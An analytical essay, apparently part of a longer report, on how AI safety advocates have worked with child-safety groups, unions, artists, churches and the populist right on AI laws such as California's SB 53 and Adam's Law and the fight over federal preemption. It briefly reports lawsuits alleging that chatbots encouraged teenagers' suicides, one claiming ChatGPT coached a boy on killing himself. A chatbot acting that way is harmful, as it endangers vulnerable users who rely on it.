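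In return, AI safety groups can offer technical knowledge. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described its role in the negotiations over the law as teaching policymakers how the latest models work. A children's charity without engineers can't easily tell which of a company's claims are true, so it benefits from an ally who can check them.

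Funders of work on catastrophic risk mostly support child-safety work indirectly. Encode names two of them, the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among its supporters. Their grants help fund its office, which works on children's bills. Encode says it takes no money from corporations or from executives at the top AI companies.

### How Encode works

Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15, because she feared that courts and other institutions would hand decisions to unreliable software. Friends failed to persuade her that much more powerful AI was coming. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT during her first year at college, and using it daily changed her mind. She now worries that society is underestimating AI.

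At the end of 2024, Encode (2024) still described itself as a youth movement with 1,300 young people behind it. That December, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation organised 27 groups to lobby House leaders for two bills on sexual deepfakes (Axios, 2024). The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's complaint. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue, had passed the Senate, but the House did not pass it that session.

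Neither bill affects how companies train or test frontier models, but Encode was also working on frontier-model bills, as a co-sponsor of California's SB 1047 and then of SB 53. Revanur explained that co-sponsors in California can sit in on negotiations over a bill's text, which outside groups usually can't do elsewhere. She says Encode used this access to stop the industry from removing SB 53's coverage of models that companies use only internally.

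Encode has since moved away from student volunteers. Revanur found that they could get many people to call a member of Congress, but the calls seldom changed the outcome. Encode now brings together organisations that already have their own views, including child-safety groups, and lets mothers who have lost children speak for themselves. Revanur thinks it would be dishonest to call herself the voice of the people when people's opinions about AI vary so much.

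This partly answers Leicht's worry about astroturfing, because the mothers were angry before any AI safety donor took an interest in them. Opponents can still trace Encode's grants, but they would struggle to argue that a bereaved parent's grief is a funded campaign.

The allies have worked together mostly to defend state AI laws. Encode's Adam Billen runs monthly calls that reach hundreds of them, and by May 2026 they were in their third fight against preemption. Revanur said it is much easier to unite people with different goals against a common enemy than to get them to support the same thing. A mother who wants limits on companion chatbots and a researcher who wants tests for dangerous capabilities both lose if Congress cancels the states' laws, so they can oppose preemption together without agreeing on what a good law would contain.

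### From the parents' lawsuits to new laws

Megan Garcia of Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether they were liable.

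Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him on how to kill himself. Garcia and Adam's father, Matthew Raine, testified to a Senate subcommittee the next month. By March 2026 at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, according to EPIC (2026), an American privacy group.

California acted first, on 13 October 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243. The law requires chatbot companies to watch for signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users that they are talking to a machine. Child-safety groups had preferred AB 1064, which would have made companies show that companion chatbots met basic safety requirements before offering them to minors, but Newsom vetoed it. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar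 lobbying campaign. The group's founder, James Steyer, called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger", as quoted in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

Newsom signed the much stricter Adam's Law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, and most of its new duties start that July, so nobody yet knows whether it will protect children. Colorado also passed a chatbot law in 2026.

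Two bipartisan Senate bills followed the parents' testimony in the autumn of 2025. The GUARD Act would bar minors from using AI companions. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs. Its liability rules would apply well beyond children's chatbots, so it is more relevant to catastrophic risk than the GUARD Act. When California's legislature passed Adam's Law the following summer, Padilla, who co-authored it, said the state was still filling a "regulatory void" left by Washington.

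### Measures that could matter for catastrophic risk

Adam's Law contains several of the duties that AI safety advocates want for frontier models, but applies them to different dangers.

| Duty in Adam's Law | What it covers | What a law on catastrophic risk would need |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | Harms to children, such as severe psychological harm | Tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control |
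| Independent audits | Compliance with the child-safety rules | The developer's safety practices as a whole |
| Incident reports | Incidents involving companion chatbots | Incidents such as an AI agent escaping onto the internet |
| Liability | Failing to take reasonable steps against harmful outputs, such as encouragement of self-harm | Large-scale harm to people who never used the model |

Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the law counts a product as a companion chatbot if it can remember past conversations and meet a user's social needs, whatever its makers designed it for. Some general-purpose chatbots from the frontier companies will probably qualify. If they do, those companies will have to assess a new version before they release it and let outsiders check their compliance.

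That could help later, because auditors and state officials will gain experience that a stricter frontier law could draw on. Revanur makes a similar argument for California's and New York's frontier laws. She thinks their main benefit is that the states are building the capacity to regulate AI at short notice. But a team that has learned to check whether a chatbot flatters teenagers still won't know how to check whether a model can help someone make a virus.

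The law also has two large gaps. It applies to chatbots that a company makes available to users in California, so it doesn't cover a powerful model that the company keeps for its own research. And a company that keeps minors off its service escapes most of the duties. Forlini reports that Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law because it doesn't allow users under 18. Eichen and Leong read the law as still requiring such a company to check users' ages and publish how it does so. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to protect children, but a model that can attack a power grid is dangerous whatever the age of its users.

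California's October 2025 child-safety package includes a less conspicuous law that may be more useful (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). It stops anyone who develops, alters or uses AI from escaping liability by arguing that the technology acted autonomously. This would matter a great deal after an accident caused by an AI agent, whoever the victims were. But the law doesn't require anyone to test a model, and courts can apply it only after the damage has occurred.

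### Age checks and civil liberties

Laws to protect children tend to require companies to work out which users are children. Under Adam's Law, a company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Asking users to tick a box confirming their age is unlikely to be enough. For chatbots that people use in a web browser, California's proposed standard would allow companies to estimate age from a person's face or ask for government identification, according to Eichen and Leong. Lawmakers and lobbyists can spend months on these questions without discussing how anyone tests a frontier model.

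Age limits and content rules also draw opposition from groups that might otherwise support AI safety. Newsom signed a package of 13 child-safety bills in one day, the most controversial of which restricts "addictive" social media for under-16s. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged him to veto that bill because it would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". The chatbot law had broader support, but if an AI safety group helps its allies with one bill, they may ask it to endorse the next.

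Encode tries to limit this danger by deciding in advance what it won't support. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, reads each child-safety bill that a partner brings and considers how it would affect free speech. Revanur says trust helps when Encode and a partner disagree. If a partner objects to a line in a bill, Encode can explain its reasons on a call, and the partner often ends up agreeing. Encode built that trust over about a year of shared campaigns, so a newcomer would probably find such conversations harder.

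Not all civil-liberties groups oppose chatbot rules. EPIC has published a model chatbot bill, and its main complaint about California's 2026 ballot measure was that the measure protected families too little.

### OpenAI and Common Sense Media

That ballot measure is a good test of whether a company can settle separately with child-safety groups. After the veto of AB 1064, Common Sense proposed putting stronger rules to voters in November 2026. OpenAI responded with a rival measure that largely repeated existing law, according to CalMatters (2026). Under both measures, whichever got more votes would prevail.

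On 9 January 2026 the two announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) presented it as the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country, with age checks, parental controls and a ban on advertising aimed at children. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote it. Steyer apparently preferred getting most of what he wanted with OpenAI's help to an expensive fight against the company.

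Other advocates objected strongly. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that two groups behind earlier California technology laws warned legislators that the measure defined "severe harms" too narrowly and would exempt AI companies from existing protections. John Bennett, who directs one of the groups, objected that Common Sense had negotiated without groups that had been lobbying together. He also pointed out that the legislature would need a two-thirds vote to amend the measure. A company that expects stricter rules in the future has good reason to want weak rules that are hard to change.

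Common Sense met with its critics in February, and the partners put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature. In March, EPIC and a coalition of other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure altogether, arguing that it limited families' ability to sue.

OpenAI then damaged its own position. The new Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition had asked child-safety organisations to support its policies without mentioning that OpenAI was funding it. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* quotes a non-profit leader who was left with "a very grimy feeling". At least two organisations withdrew, according to Futurism, and Josh Golin of the children's group Fairplay declined to join. When OpenAI published a child-safety plan in April, Fairplay's *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) dismissed it as "half-measures". AI safety donors could lose partners just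 as quickly if they hid their role.

The dispute ended with Adam's Law. Three legislators wrote it after months of talks with families, advocates and the companies, and sources told Forlini that the talks with OpenAI were sometimes tense. The law lets families sue over several kinds of violation, revives parts of AB 1064, and covers flattery and emotional manipulation, but its risk assessments still include psychological harm only when it is severe. OpenAI endorsed the law, a year after favouring a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

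So the separate agreement lasted only weeks, because the groups that Common Sense had left out used their own access to legislators. The threat of a ballot fight may also have helped them by giving OpenAI a reason to negotiate. Their success is less reassuring for AI safety advocates, because the dispute was over how well to protect children, and the companies could settle it without accepting any new limit on frontier development. If a company offered child-safety groups an excellent national law in exchange for preemption of the states' frontier laws, some groups might reasonably accept.

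### Whether the alliance has produced a frontier law

No rule on frontier models has clearly passed because of child-safety groups. Encode helped pass SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which requires outside audits of frontier companies' safety practices. But when Revanur explains how these laws passed, she mentions the experts' report to Newsom, the unions and actors who supported SB 1047, and how each state's law made the next state more comfortable. She attributes OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill partly to complaints from its employees.

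The mothers appear in her account of the campaign against preemption. The alliance has a stronger claim to credit there, since the three state laws would have little effect if Congress had overridden them. But child-safety groups were one part of a coalition that also included conservatives and musicians, and the coalition might have won without them.

The two causes are still mostly separate among politicians. Encode looks for candidates who want to act on both catastrophic risk and nearer problems such as children's safety, and Revanur says such candidates have been hard to find. California now requires independent audits of companion chatbots that children use, but it dropped the audits of frontier developers from SB 53 to get the bill passed.

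## Working with unions, artists and creative workers

Unions can stop work, unlike parents' groups and charities. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and its actors for 118, partly over AI, and both won contracts that limit how studios can use it. A year later the actors' union campaigned for a law to prevent AI disasters, a subject much less connected to its members' work.

### What workers want from AI rules

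Creative workers want companies to ask permission before copying their work, voices or faces, and to pay for it. Like other employees, they also want limits on how far software can replace them and a say in how their employers introduce it.

Some of what unions and artists want would also help reduce catastrophic risk. Employers who have to negotiate before adopting a new system will adopt it more slowly, which gives people more time to find its faults. A law that makes developers pay for damage could help both an actor whose face appears in a fake film and the victims of a cyberattack. If developers had to disclose their training data, illustrators could find out whether a company had copied their work, and safety auditors could check whether a model had been trained on research about dangerous viruses. Both workers and safety advocates want governments to limit the power of a few AI companies.

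But most union agreements cover how one employer uses AI, which has little effect on what the next model can do.

### The Hollywood contracts

Under the writers' 2023 contract, a studio cannot hand a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay only a rewrite fee. Writers Guild of America West's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the union would treat that writer as the project's first writer. Studios must also disclose any AI-generated material they give a writer, and cannot require writers to use AI.

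According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, studios proposed to scan background actors for half a day's pay and then use the scans for any purpose, including training AI. SAG-AFTRA, the union of about 160,000 actors and other performers, instead won a rule that studios need a performer's consent to use a digital replica and usually have to pay again. But the union told members in *A.I. Consent* (2024) that a producer can refuse to hire an actor who won't agree to a replica.

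Both unions negotiated new contracts in 2026 without a strike.

| | 2023 contracts | 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts written by AI | They cannot reduce a writer's pay or credit | None |
| Training AI on writers' work | The guild reserved the right to argue that it is prohibited | Studios must notify the guild if they license work for training, and the guild can ask to discuss payment |
| Digital replicas of actors | Consent, and usually further pay | Some new limits on their use |
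| Synthetic performers, who are not based on any real person | Notice to the union and a chance to bargain, with claims limited to money | Producers must show "significant additional value", and damages can exceed what an actor would have earned |

The writers' new right is modest. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, the guild is guaranteed a discussion of payment but not payment itself. People familiar with the talks told TheWrap that the studios did not want to set a price because none of them was about to sign such a licence (*Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*).

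The studios used a similar argument with the actors. Many people had expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Producers who gave a role to a synthetic performer would have had to pay into a fund what a human would have earned. Studio sources said the tax was a non-starter because the studios had no plans yet to use such performers, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*.

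The union got a more flexible rule instead. A producer has to show that the synthetic performer adds "significant additional value" that neither a human actor nor a replica of one could. The contract doesn't define that phrase, so an arbitrator may have to decide. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month and hopes the delay and uncertainty will put producers off. More than 90% of the members who voted approved the deal, but turnout was only about 19%, as Dalton (2026) reported in *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*.

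Both unions also accepted four-year contracts instead of the usual three-year ones. Writers Guild of America East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* acknowledges that the writers did so to rescue their health plan. In return, the studios agreed to put in $280 million of new money. This was probably a sensible bargain for people about to lose their health cover. But the writers now have little chance of getting better AI terms before May 2030, and AI may have changed their industry completely by then.

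### Why a strike cannot stop a training run

A studio cannot finish a film without actors, so every day of a strike costs it money. Strikes don't put the same pressure on an AI company, because it doesn't employ the actors or writers whose work it uses and can train a model on scripts from the last fifty years even during a writers' strike.

Writers often cannot refuse permission either, because the studio usually owns the script. In December 2024 the Writers Guild had to ask the heads of seven studios, by letter, to stop AI companies from taking its members' work. The 2026 clause on licences also depends on the studios, since it covers only work that a studio chooses to license, not films that a developer copies without asking.

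Creative workers may lose power over studios. The more of a film a studio can make with AI, the less a strike can hurt it, so these workers have a reason to seek laws while they still have bargaining power. The workers with direct power over AI training are the researchers at AI companies and the people who build and run data centres.

### Copyright and safety

Copyright law lets artists challenge AI developers directly, with mixed results so far. In February 2025 a federal judge ruled that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by using Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to train a competing research tool. Hollywood's unions supported that ruling on appeal. In June 2025 another judge found that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated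 files, but it did not have to withdraw any models.

In October 2026 the writers' and actors' unions joined a brief supporting the New York Times in its case against OpenAI and Microsoft.

Creative workers have made less progress with legislators. In 2025 SAG-AFTRA and groups representing concept artists and voice actors sponsored AB 412, a California bill that would require developers to disclose the copyrighted material they train on. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, said it "merely provides the copyright holder with notice", according to KQED's *Hollywood Actors Take the Fight Against AI to Sacramento*, but it did not pass that year. Politico quoted Animation Guild president Danny Lin saying that Los Angeles was "bleeding out", and described 2025 as disappointing for copyright campaigners in California.

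Some safety advocates think these campaigns do nothing for safety, because a model trained on licensed books is as dangerous as one trained on stolen books. Strict copyright rules might help the richest companies, which can afford licences that smaller competitors can't. Training could also move to countries with looser laws.

Other safety advocates have urged donors to pay for artists' lawsuits. They argue that the lawsuits rely on existing laws, and that a movement unwilling to help enforce those laws has little reason to expect companies to obey new ones. Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over internal documents.

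The sceptics are mostly right about payments. The Anthropic settlement was very large for a copyright case, but the company kept training models. Copyright would slow frontier AI substantially only if courts made developers withdraw models or if licences became too expensive even for the largest companies. Disclosure is a better basis for an alliance, but a law like AB 412 would need to cover more than copyrighted material to help safety auditors.

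### Hollywood and SB 1047

The clearest case of joint action was over SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SAG-AFTRA wrote to Newsom in support, calling the bill "a measured first step". The Service Employees International Union, with nearly two million members, and the National Organization for Women also backed it, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024).

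Then more than 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures published their own letter. The signatories included Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal and several leaders of the actors' union. They thanked Newsom for signing laws to protect artists but said this bill was "about protecting everyone", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024).

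It is unclear who first brought the bill to the union. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California’s AI safety bill* quotes a person in touch with the celebrities as saying that one of the signatories wrote the letter. If so, the actors did more than lend their names to someone else's campaign. SAG-AFTRA was then following 18 other AI bills, mostly about subjects such as deepfakes and copyright, and had never before campaigned for one outside its own industry.

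The union's experience helps explain its interest. Its letter mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons, but also the fake pornography and stolen likenesses that its members already faced. Jason Winston George, an actor who had helped negotiate the 2023 contract, called the union's members "the canaries in the coal mine". Christian Nunes, the president of the National Organization for Women, saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies to account.

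The actors won more that September than the safety advocates did. Twelve days before the veto, Newsom signed two laws backed by SAG-AFTRA on digital replicas. One voids contract terms that let a replica do an actor's work without describing specifically how the producer will use it, unless a lawyer or union represented the actor. The other requires producers to get permission from a dead performer's estate to use a replica. According to the same contact, some of the celebrities suspected that Newsom had "played them" by signing these laws with great ceremony so that he could veto the bigger bill.

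Safety advocates got publicity and a reply to the charge that only a few worried researchers wanted the bill. They may also have gained a lasting ally in Sean Astin, who wrote Newsom his own detailed letter. Astin is now president of SAG-AFTRA and led its 2026 negotiations.

Most other AI bills that unions support in California concern the workplace. In 2025 the state's union federation sponsored the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss people, but Newsom vetoed it. The Teamsters pushed for a rule requiring driverless lorries to carry a human operator, and Newsom vetoed versions of it in 2023 and 2024. Safety groups could earn goodwill by supporting such bills, but these would not have required frontier developers to test their models.

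### Nurses and the freeze coalition

National Nurses United is the only union listed as a partner of the October 2026 walkout, although leaders of national unions helped found its organiser, Irreplaceable, according to KQED. It is unclear whether the union asked to join or Irreplaceable approached it.

The nurses had already been campaigning about AI for their own reasons. National Nurses United's *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand ‘Palantir Out!’* (2026) describes hundreds of nurses and supporters protesting in August and stopping traffic in eight cities to press hospitals to cut ties with Palantir.

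A dispute in New York shows why nurses might want more than a contract. Montefiore Medical Center laid off 12 experienced nurses and replaced them with AI software, months after a strike won protections against automation, according to *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* (2026). A member of the union's executive committee said the layoffs broke the contract. *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026), published by the World Socialist Web Site, a fierce critic of the union's leaders, argues that the contract never contained any meaningful protection. Organisers responded to the layoffs with a day of protest that also called for a single public health insurer, a demand unrelated to frontier AI.

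Irreplaceable got to use the name of a large, well-organised union, and the nurses got another platform, but there is little sign that either gained much more. The rally at OpenAI was tiny, even though the nurses had shown two months earlier that they could bring out hundreds of people to protest about hospitals.

### When unions settle

Safety advocates worry that a union will drop out once an employer offers it enough, and there are precedents. In 1960 dockworkers on the American West Coast let employers bring in machines in exchange for a promise of no layoffs and a fund of about $29 million, which paid for early retirement among other things. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced an academy to train teachers in using AI, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

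Union leaders can reply that members elect them to protect jobs and pay, and that a guarantee in a contract is worth more to a worker than a bill that may never pass. Job guarantees also make automation less profitable. A union that has settled with employers can still lobby. The Writers Guild, for example, endorsed a federal bill on labelling AI content that was introduced in the same month its members approved their new contract. But a union with a good contract will probably put less effort into restraining frontier AI, especially if AI companies fund some of its programmes.

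### Data centres divide the unions

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres. Sanders's office presented the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Leaders of several major unions have joined Sanders to warn that AI could destroy jobs (Shapero, *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*), but a union can share that worry without supporting a moratorium.

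Electricians, pipefitters and ironworkers have good reason to oppose a moratorium on building data centres. Building a large one provides well-paid work for thousands of people, and the companies want to build many more. Supporters of a moratorium answer that these jobs end when the building is finished, and that the computers inside may then replace other union members. They are asking a lot of electricians, who would lose wages now to prevent a harm that may later fall on somebody else.

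This is a much bigger problem for people who want a freeze than for people who want testing or licensing. An electrician loses nothing if an auditor has to examine a model before its release, so a safety group that demands this can work with both nurses and building workers. A group that campaigns against data centres will probably have to choose between them.

### Whether talk of extinction is advertising

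Many artists distrust warnings about superintelligence because AI companies also issue them. If a company says its product might take over the world, investors may conclude that the product is very powerful. The warnings also draw attention away from people who are losing work today. The comedian Adam Conover, who supported SB 1047, said in his video for the bill that much of the talk about a robot uprising was "fluff and BS and marketing".

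Safety advocates can answer the claim that the danger of AI is only a sales pitch by pointing out that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which would be odd if fear of disaster were good for business. Some of the people warning about the danger have also left the industry, including Geoffrey Hinton, who resigned from Google to speak freely. This is a strong reply, but a company can sincerely fear its product and still profit from sounding impressive.

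The two sides can work together without settling this. Conover backed the bill because he thought the billionaires running the industry were "causing real risks", regardless of what he thought about the robots. A safety group would have a harder time getting him to campaign for a ban on superintelligence, because he would first have to believe that someone might build it.

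## Working with religious groups and the populist right

In July 2025 the US Senate rejected a plan to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The White House and much of the technology industry had backed the plan, but some of President Trump's most loyal supporters did a great deal to defeat it. Safety advocates have since sought more help from the populist right and from churches, although few people in either group were initially worried about losing control of AI.

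### What moves these opponents

Many Christians object to the goal of building advanced AI as well as to its effects. Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* (Woolf) that evangelicals believe God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works on Steve Bannon's podcast, calls the attempt to build a greater mind "among the most blasphemous endeavors". Progress on alignment would not answer this objection, because even an obedient superintelligence would take a place that believers think belongs to God or to people.

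Other motives are more familiar, such as protecting children. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former teacher, told Woolf that "we don't beta-test on our kids". Many conservatives also believe that social media companies stifled their speech during the pandemic, so they distrust the same companies with AI. Others care most about states' rights and would oppose a federal ban on state laws whatever the subject.

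| Who | Main concern | What they have asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Bannon, former Trump strategist | Power of technology companies | Government testing and approval of powerful models before release |
| Senator Josh Hawley | Power of technology companies | No ban on state laws, and federal testing of the most advanced models |
| Senator Marsha Blackburn | Children and musicians | Freedom for states to protect both |
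| Evangelical ministers | Humanity's place in creation | Responsible development, without a slowdown |
| Pope Leo XIV | Human dignity and work | AI that serves people and does not concentrate power |
| Humans First, a campaign group | Control by a few companies | Mandatory testing, and limits on data centres |

Hawley's testing proposal comes closest to what safety advocates want. In September 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced models to federal tests, including tests for loss of control.

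### The ministers and the pope

In May 2025 a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House urging caution about AI. But they said they wanted to see "the AI revolution accelerating responsibly" and did not want it to slow down, so their letter offers little support for a pause.

A year later, Leo XIV published his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching. In *Magnifica humanitas*, he warns that "new forms of dehumanisation" may overshadow human dignity (LaPresse, 2026). He released it for the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, an encyclical about the rights of industrial workers. *Pope Leo’s ‘Magnifica humanitas’* (Piro, 2026) lists the new encyclical's main appeals, which are for truth, the dignity of work, social justice and peace. These appeals would be more useful to union organisers than to people worried about extinction.

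An encyclical does not bind any government, but a Catholic legislator who wants strict AI rules can defend them by citing the pope instead of a research institute in California. The Vatican also has diplomats in most countries and observer status at the United Nations, which no AI safety group can match. There is little sign so far that the encyclical has changed a vote on AI. But American officials have worried about Catholic leaders before, as when Reagan's aides tried to separate the bishops from the nuclear freeze campaign.

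### How the 2025 moratorium fell

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's budget bill in May 2025. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a populist congresswoman, said she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. Even with every Democrat's vote, opponents needed four Republicans to remove the moratorium.

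Child-safety and AI safety groups did much of the formal organising. Encode, Common Sense Media, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance led a coalition of more than 140 organisations against the moratorium (Encode AI, 2025). Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation also helped organise a letter from state lawmakers of both parties, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. Inside Privacy reports that the other opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

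Conservatives ran their own campaign against the moratorium. The activist Mike Davis went on Bannon's show and urged viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for technology monopolies. In an interview that TechYes reprinted from The Verge, he said 3,000 people had contacted senators 9,000 times. Davis also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State* (2025). The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also opposed the moratorium.

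On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn agreed a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter. It would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, such as those protecting children. Blackburn hoped that Cruz would then help her own bill on children's online safety, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

That night the research group Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published an analysis of the text. It found that the exemptions might not work as Blackburn intended, because even exempt laws were still not allowed to place an undue burden on AI systems. On Monday, advocacy groups brought the analysis to Senate leaders, while Bannon and Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. She dropped the deal that evening and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the moratorium.

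The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 early on Tuesday. This margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had already broken with their party, and Susan Collins co-sponsored the amendment. With Blackburn, that made five Republicans, one more than opponents needed. Cruz saw that he would lose and endorsed the amendment, after which other senators had little reason to defend the moratorium.

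### How much the safety groups contributed

Transformer gives Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI much of the credit, since Blackburn might not have changed her mind without them. But it describes the result as more a victory for opponents of the technology industry than for AI safety, and says a moratorium covering only laws on extreme risks would probably have passed.

The failed compromise supports that bet. Blackburn was willing to suspend state laws on frontier models for five years, as long as laws protecting children and performers stayed in force. She withdrew when she learned that the text might not protect those laws.

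Even so, the safety groups' lawyers could explain to Blackburn why her exemption might fail, which Bannon's listeners could not. A senator who believes she has won an exemption can ignore thousands of angry callers, but that explanation is harder to ignore. The callers in turn helped the lawyers by making the deal politically painful. Blackburn heard from both within about a day, so nobody can say which mattered more.

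### Preemption after the vote

By November 2025, Republican leaders were trying again to block states from enforcing AI laws, this time hoping to use the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025). Opponents ranged from Bannon to Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor (UnHerd, 2025). In a Gallup survey quoted by Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security. Congress passed the defence bill without the ban.

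Trump then acted without Congress, signing an order on 11 December that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is right, but a state can still back down to avoid lawsuits and the loss of funds.

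Lawsuits may have helped weaken Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, and in May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado had already postponed the original law, however, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change. In June, ABC News reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's warning (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*, 2026).

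In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a statement suggesting that existing federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC also disputes this.

Congress has moved towards narrower preemption:

- In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Steinhauser praised its focus on loss of control but told ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".
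- In July the pair introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on developers in just three areas, namely risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.
- On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive.

The July version shows why safety advocates cannot leave this fight to their allies. It kept states' power to protect minors but restricted the rules on frontier developers that Encode had helped win in California, New York and Illinois. A child-safety group or a populist senator could have accepted it without giving up much. Trahan's later proposal would protect those laws, but lawmakers still have to settle who decides whether a state law is more protective than the federal one.

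### The letter to Trump

Populists have had less success when they ask for something new. On 18 May 2026, more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, asked him to test and approve the most powerful models before companies release them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reported that Humans First led the effort and that the signatories included Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute.

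That week Trump was due to sign a much weaker order, which would only have invited companies to cooperate. He cancelled the signing after a few last-minute phone calls (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Fortune (2026) attributed the reversal to technology billionaires. The order he eventually signed in June was also voluntary. Bannon's supporters could help block a measure in the Senate, where four Republican votes were enough, but here executives had more influence with the president.

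### David Sacks and regulatory capture

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI since the start of his second term, holds the main opposing view on the right. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. Axios reported that Sacks used the phrase again to describe Dario Amodei's November 2026 plan to slow frontier AI development.

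The theory is plausible. A rich company can afford auditors and lawyers that a start-up cannot, and a waiting period between models could keep the leading company ahead. The theory also appeals to populists, who already suspect large technology companies of rigging the rules. If they decide that AI safety is Anthropic's business strategy, Bannon's side of the alliance could collapse.

But Sacks's argument fits California's laws poorly, because SB 53 exempts start-ups from most of its duties and several of the largest companies fought SB 1047. His argument is stronger against licensing, because a newcomer would have to satisfy the same regulator as Google before selling its first advanced model.

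### Humans First and the price of the alliance

Humans First tried to unite the left and right in one organisation. In March 2026 it held a meeting in a New York church hall, where Joe Allen represented the populist right. One organiser, Jeremy Ornstein, had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a climate group hostile to Trump. Half an hour into the meeting, Sacks called the group "a censorship power play" on X, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

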